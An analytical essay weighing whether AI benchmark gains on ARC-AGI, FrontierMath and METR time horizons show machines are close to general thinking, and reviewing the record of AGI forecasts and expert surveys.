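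Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) admit in *ARC-AGI-2* that the first version of their benchmark had flaws. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules, and the entries together solved 49 per cent, mostly by the same method. But over the next few years the best score reached only about 34 per cent, even as developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Then in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 88 per cent at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

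For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers combined several rules in one puzzle or made each step depend on the result of the last. They compared all the puzzles and removed any that could probably be solved by the same program as another. They also tested 407 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which is what they mean when they say that people can solve all of them. The average person does not solve them all, and about 75 per cent of people's attempts succeeded.

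The released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is fair because only the puzzles changed. Chollet and colleagues don't consider scores below 5 per cent meaningful, so in May 2025 o3's success had hardly carried over to the second version. By February 2026, however, the best model scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

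The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that language models scored over 90 per cent on many tests of knowledge but under 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are independent. But the two abilities could be strongly correlated across models even if every model scored low on ARC-AGI-2, and the ARC-AGI-2 figure is out of date.

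In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, suggests another explanation for the rise, which is that developers had trained models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps without meaning to. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and learn from the solutions that worked. As evidence, the foundation cites a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched numbers to colours with the code that ARC puzzles use, although nobody had told it the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on them.

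### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing games and the others in the set. They also made the 110 hidden games different from the 25 public ones, so that training on the public ones should be of limited use.

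Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Again, the claim that people solve 100 per cent of the games means that somebody solved each one. The foundation then compares a model with the people who finished. If a person in the middle of that group completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)<sup>2</sup>. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

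The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The formula makes weak results look even weaker, so a model can complete some levels and still score this low. The foundation stopped a model when it had taken five times as many actions as a person, so the lowest score for a completed level was about 4 per cent. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the total. A model that slowly finished only the first level of every game would score about 0.27 per cent. The first levels are meant to be easy, though, so 0.50 per cent is still a very poor result.

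In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5, 88.3 and 30.16 per cent on the three versions at the same setting, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Like o3 a year earlier, it did much better on the older puzzles, but this time the score on the newest version was well above zero. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that version under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent under different ones.

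### What the harness adds

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new screen, passes the model's choice to the game, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see on the next turn.

A harness can also contain a lot of human cleverness. Researchers at Duke University built one for ARC-AGI-3 after studying a few of the public games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but the score on another game stayed at 0.0. The foundation reasonably concluded that scores from such a harness mostly measure how well its builders understood particular games, and left special harnesses out of its official scores.

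The harnesses behind Astra's two scores are more general. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI designed these memory features for its own models.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard conditions in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, even though OpenAI credited it with solving a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much better results from keeping the reasoning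 and condensing old material. ARC Prize answered that it uses the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models had used different harnesses, and says TNW had made this mistake too. It adds that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, so memory made far more difference than extra reasoning.

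The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, but the 99.9 per cent score seems fairer for judging what a machine can do, because a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly. Unlike the Duke harness, the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels and invented its own shorthand to record the rules it discovered.

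### Two readings of the ARC scores

A critic of the first-step inference can find support in this record. High scores on the first version did not carry over to the second, nor did high scores on the second carry over to the third. If the early puzzles had measured a general ability to deal with the unfamiliar, a model that was good at them should have managed the next set at once. Developers seem to have needed time to prepare their models for each new kind of puzzle, whereas a person in an ordinary job has to handle new problems without six months of preparation.

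Optimists can point to the speed of progress. Models took about five years to beat the first version, less than a year to beat the second and about six months to beat the third. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 per cent on the third version. By September a model was learning hidden games that it had never seen in fewer moves than most people needed. Preparation alone can't easily explain this, because the hidden games differ from the public ones and from each other.

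Both patterns are less informative than they look. The designers aim for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a new version almost has to start with low scores, even if models have become much better at unfamiliar problems. The quick rises are ambiguous because once a version is public, developers can train models on thousands of similar games, and they rarely publish what they used. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after ARC-AGI-3, so their developers could have done this.

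A better test would be to give a finished model new puzzles that the designers had chosen without checking which ones defeat machines. If its first scores were close to people's, the critic's reading would be hard to defend. Until somebody does this, the ARC results are good evidence that machines can now learn the rules of small, strange worlds by trying things out, but weaker evidence that they can do so in any world without first being trained on similar ones.

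### Research mathematics

Some sceptics said that language models can't do mathematics, not just that they fail on unfamiliar problems. Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, is a demanding test of this claim because its problems are at research level. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

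The two scores are not for exactly the same test, because Epoch had since corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, a score of 5 per cent on the whole tier would have been less than 9 per cent on the rest, so the corrections can't account for much of the increase.

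Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Contamination might have raised the score, but it can't explain the recent proofs of previously unproved theorems, since there were no answers to leak. The prediction that language models would never do serious mathematics was wrong.

But a computer can check both the answers to FrontierMath problems and whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 game, so success at both is little evidence of how well a machine would do on tasks where nobody can be certain whether the result is right.

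## From test scores to real work

Most paid work has no answer key. A manager may change her mind halfway through a project, and two customers may disagree about whether the result is good. In The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that benchmark scores rarely predict what an AI system can do in the real world. One of her examples is a 2018 neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions, so it would have been little use to a doctor who measured every lesion.

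Language models can do many kinds of tasks, so their test scores might predict performance on real work better than a single-purpose program's would. To check this, researchers need a measure that applies to both real jobs and test items, and the most widely used one is time.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it:

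1. METR pays specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores the attempts, mostly by computer.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
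4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

The curve has this form:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another problem.

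Horizons have grown quickly. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes. A year later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and then 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. The writer Ramez Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two figures give b = 1, and the model should succeed at 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks. On the same curve, the success rate reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

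Even when a model's overall success rate is 50 per cent, its chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every time at another third. Its results varied from one attempt to the next only on the rest.

### How exact the horizons are

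The highest figures are the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos is only a minimum.

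The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that METR may have underestimated human times by ignoring people who tried a task and failed. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore more dependable as a measure of the rate of progress than of what a particular model can do.

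Even the rate of improvement needs careful interpretation, because multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor does not always make it harder for machines by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 could do tasks of about 40 minutes in late 2024. Most of that increase falls within the range where difficulty hardly rose, so it overstates how much the models had improved. The later rise to 12 hours or more is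 beyond that range and is not overstated for this reason.

### Other kinds of task

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on other benchmarks, though often with poorer data. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving cars improved more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

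Physical work has been particularly hard for language models. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs had them direct a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 per cent. Those models are now old, so the result better illustrates how far language skill had failed to carry over to physical work by 2025 than what robots can do today.

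METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, which is a clear failure. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though that result is open to dispute because people disagree about philosophy.

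These weaknesses fit Narayanan's suggestion that machines reason best where they get quick and accurate feedback. It may take years to learn whether someone chose the right research direction.

### Inside the AI companies

The best evidence about real work comes from companies that record how their own staff use AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through a task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed research tasks by themselves in March and October 2026. The last two rows of this table are rough estimates, made by drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month:

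| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimated 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months usually given for METR's tasks. But the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Agents were succeeding at many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. These estimates come from a curve drawn through only two success rates, which is very little data, and the 80 per cent horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, Naam reached a similar figure for October from OpenAI's more detailed data, 16 minutes after some adjustments in the agents' favour. Naam's figure for Google was about nine minutes.

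Naam argues that well-known charts of AI progress therefore badly mislead people about real work. At 80 per cent success, he says, the charts imply that agents can do tasks 33 times as long as those they can do at OpenAI. He extrapolated the longer length, which nobody measured, from the models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the length doubles with every five points. If we use Mythos's four hours instead, the gap falls to 15-fold, though Mythos is older than the best models OpenAI was using in October.

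The two sets of tasks are also timed differently. METR times people who are new to the project, whom it compares to freelancers or new employees. Naam acknowledges that somebody who already knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a person, a task it counts as 16 minutes could take METR's specialists well over two hours. That would account for most of the gap. But METR's chart would still not be a reliable forecast of how soon agents could replace experienced staff, because the agents would have to match those faster workers.

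The agents' success at OpenAI also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives earlier figures, which show that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

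None of this comes from a controlled experiment. The Russian technology site iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff began handing over vaguer and harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned to pick the jobs that agents do well.

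### High scores and rejected work

Some researchers have asked the people who wanted the work whether they would accept it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, which would have been astonishing a few years earlier, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can carry out every technical step of a study and still not produce good research.

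In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which score highest on its Capabilities Index. The index ranks models against one another, so a model can come first and still fall short of a fixed standard. Failing one employer's standard also doesn't show how close the models came to meeting it.

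The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, building plans and data analyses. An agent succeeds if a reasonable client would find its work at least as acceptable as the freelancer's. At the launch the best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects, although models were already scoring near the top on many exams. That figure is more than a year old, too old to describe current agents.

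Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, each with tests to check the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found contamination, which inflates scores. A buyer can't learn much about which model to use from a benchmark with both faults, and OpenAI recommended dropping it.

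### Where the gains carried over

Agents have done some very large real projects well. In 2026 they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port came to 535,496 lines and would surely have taken a human team many months, so it is hard to dismiss as a toy problem. But a port has a great advantage over most projects because the old program already shows what the new one should do. The engineer could compare the two and did not have to decide what was worth building.

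Better models also help people work faster. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a company's records, but the study covered only one task, and a program's running time is very easy to measure.

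The largest claim is about a whole company, Anthropic. METR examined its internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff were using AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

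Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that high scores have no practical consequences, because models that were good only at tests would not have been much help in building better models.

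### Why results fall short of scores

A gap may arise because the test measured too little. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score them all, none requires working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. METR later found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a computer checked it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, which is too strong, since success has also been rising on the real tasks at OpenAI. But when a test leaves out the difficult part of a job, a high score is not evidence that the machine can do the job, so the first-step inference lacks its premise.

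Another reason is that models are unreliable over long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. If slips were the only problem, and equally likely in every hour of every task, a model's 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The actual ratio is lower, at a quarter or less for Mythos, on Naam's figure, and about an eighth in the rough October estimate for OpenAI. A low ratio suggests that a model is much more likely to fail some tasks than others of the same length. METR also saw this when GPT-5 failed a third of its tasks on every attempt.

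Occasional slips are easier to fix than persistent failures. A developer can have a second model check the work, or run the same task five times and keep the best result, provided somebody can recognise it. Neither helps with a task that the model fails every time. Persistent failure at tasks that skilled people can do is therefore stronger evidence than occasional slips against the claim that the machine is close to general thinking.

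Finally, the people and organisations around a model may hold up the work. In a study from September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This gap could arise even if all the extra code were excellent. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed to release a program, a figure chosen here to fit the result and not measured in the study, and that testing, approval and planning take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, and releases rise by 30 per cent. A company full of brilliant programmers would face the same delays, so a gap of this kind has no bearing on whether machines are close to thinking.

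It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. In February 2026 another Hong, with colleagues, reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology procedures in a laboratory. Some could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the central series of tasks, and the trial found no significant benefit from the models. The models may have given poor advice, or the novices may have asked the wrong questions or lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. Because only a handful of people in either group succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

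## Forecasts of when machines will match human thinking

The first-step inference is partly a claim about timing, since it concludes that machines will think "soon". A manager deciding whether to hire people or wait for better agents also needs a date. Researchers have offered dates since the 1950s, and enough have passed that we can score the early forecasts.

### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon told an audience that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". Dreyfus, who quotes the speech, reports that Simon expected these machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years, and a bolder one in 1960. Mitchell quotes similar predictions that Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky made soon afterwards.

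| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | No, and critics still argue about later programs |
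| Simon, 1957: most theories in psychology will take the form of programs or statements about them | 1967 | No, and most still don't |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | No |
| Shannon, 1961: a laboratory will produce something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971 to 1976 | No |
| Minsky, 1967: researchers will have "substantially solved" the problems of creating AI within a generation | About 1997 | No |

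None of the seven forecasts came true on time. The two about specific tasks, chess and theorems, came true about thirty years late, and the broadest ones still haven't clearly come true.

Simon's reasoning was close to a pure first-step inference. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw cited their experience with logic and chess, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power that computers needed, although their chess program was not yet fully debugged. One reviewer was just as easily impressed by Gelernter's geometry program, and praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the proof in about 300 AD.

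These failures are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because until machines reach general thinking, every forecast of it whose date has passed must be wrong, however good the forecaster was. A forecast for 2080 can't fail this way for another half-century. The record therefore shows that the forecasters who predicted the earliest dates were wrong, but it would look much the same whether thinking machines were five years away or a hundred.

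The boldest forecasts were also less widely shared than their fame suggests. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI even by 2014. Some later optimists have come closer than Simon did. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. If that happens in 2030, his 17-year forecast will have been off by about five years.

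### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered by searching the literature from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 could be turned into a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a person's. The most common forecast put that date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

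If people say "about twenty years" whatever the evidence, that forecast should not change anyone's mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds that older and newer forecasts are spread over similar dates, except for the very oldest forecasts. This is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events. The forecasts also differ by as much as a century, so many must be badly wrong, even if they are somewhat informative as a group.

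The paper's other well-known finding, that experts' forecasts look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) reports in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of an argument or a model. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, therefore counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that the finding was an error.

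When Armstrong then regrouped the predictions, 54 per cent of forecasts by people who worked specifically on general AI placed it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of forecasts by other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, but the difference makes sense, because people who expect general AI within their careers have a good reason to work on it. Their optimism may have led them into the field and need not come from anything they learned there.

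### Surveys and their definitions

A survey can reach researchers who would never volunteer a date. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run one four times since 2016. It asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results, including those of the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024:

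| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released in that interval. Many of the researchers may have made the first-step inference themselves, bringing their dates forward because a machine could suddenly hold a conversation. That would be reasonable if they had learned something about how far the method could go, and less so if they were only impressed. The latest two results also fall within the familiar range of 15 to 25 years, but the group brought its date forward by 17 years between 2022 and 2024, so it was at least responding to something.

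The dates depend heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts asked other participants when machines would be able to do every occupation, and they gave an even chance of this by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply in 2042, they should be able to do every occupation too. The researchers don't know why the answers are 56 years apart. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the occupation question also drew much later dates in earlier rounds. The fall from 2061 to 2042 is therefore more informative than either date, because it compares answers to the same question over time.

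The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three pairs and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement. Even if three researchers each gave a single year, say 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median would be 2040 but the mean would be about 2057.

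The respondents to the AI Impacts survey do not represent everyone who works on AI. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. It took the addresses from papers at six leading conferences and journals, where the companies building the most advanced models now publish less, so it probably reached too few of their staff. That might make the forecast dates too late. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early.

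Another large survey gives a later date. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other kinds of events. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent chance and a median of 2047.

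The median forecast of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. With an 80 per cent chance of that, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other. The definition of AGI also requires much more than general thinking, which requires only the ability of a capable adult. A machine could reach general thinking years before it outperformed nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and engineers.

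The institute's panel also shows how easily a forecast can be misreported. On another question, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The two claims are very different, because if every panellist were certain that exactly 23 per cent would choose "rapid", they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

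Forecasts sometimes move later, as the median date for "weakly general AI" did between August 2025 and July 2026 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. To count, one system must pass several specific tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game, so the forecasts may include time for somebody to run the tests.

### Whether researchers think a breakthrough is needed

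Some surveys cover methods instead of dates. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that around three quarters of AI experts don't think that making language models bigger will lead to AGI. The figure matches a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches, by using more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could hold this view and still expect researchers to find whatever else is needed.

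A small survey from October 2026 suggests that some researchers think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough but also that it already exists or will within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, of whom 52.4 per cent thought such a breakthrough was needed. Yet 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, a total of 66 per cent. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 per cent must have held both views, because 66 and 52.4 add up to about 118. Cybernews used an easier definition of AGI than the Forecasting Research Institute, requiring only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in training. With so few respondents, the exact percentages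 deserve little weight.

### Too slow on tests and too fast on thinking

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models would improve on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a panel's forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent.

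In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's longest 80 per cent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30 per cent, while another quarter put it at 81 per cent. In 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician was choosing the direction, so it is debatable whether AI "solved" it, but the more hopeful experts were clearly closer to the truth.

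Some forecasters were too cautious, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. The forecasters were largely junior AI professionals, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success at predicting test scores doesn't show that they are right about when machines will think.

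Forecasts that machines would soon take over real work have a worse record. Mitchell collected forecasts that millions of self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Bouchard adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. Bouchard also notes that in March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code by that September. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. None of these forecasts came true on time, though Musk's is hard to judge because he gave no test.

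Forecasters can make both kinds of error at once, because a test is a fixed target and general thinking is not. Suppose someone expects five remaining obstacles to take four years each, one after another, for a total of twenty years. If each obstacle takes only two years, machines will keep improving faster than that person expects. But if there turn out to be fifteen obstacles, overcoming them all will take thirty years. People tend to discover the extra obstacles only after machines have passed the earlier tests, as happened when high exam scores did not make agents reliable at office work.

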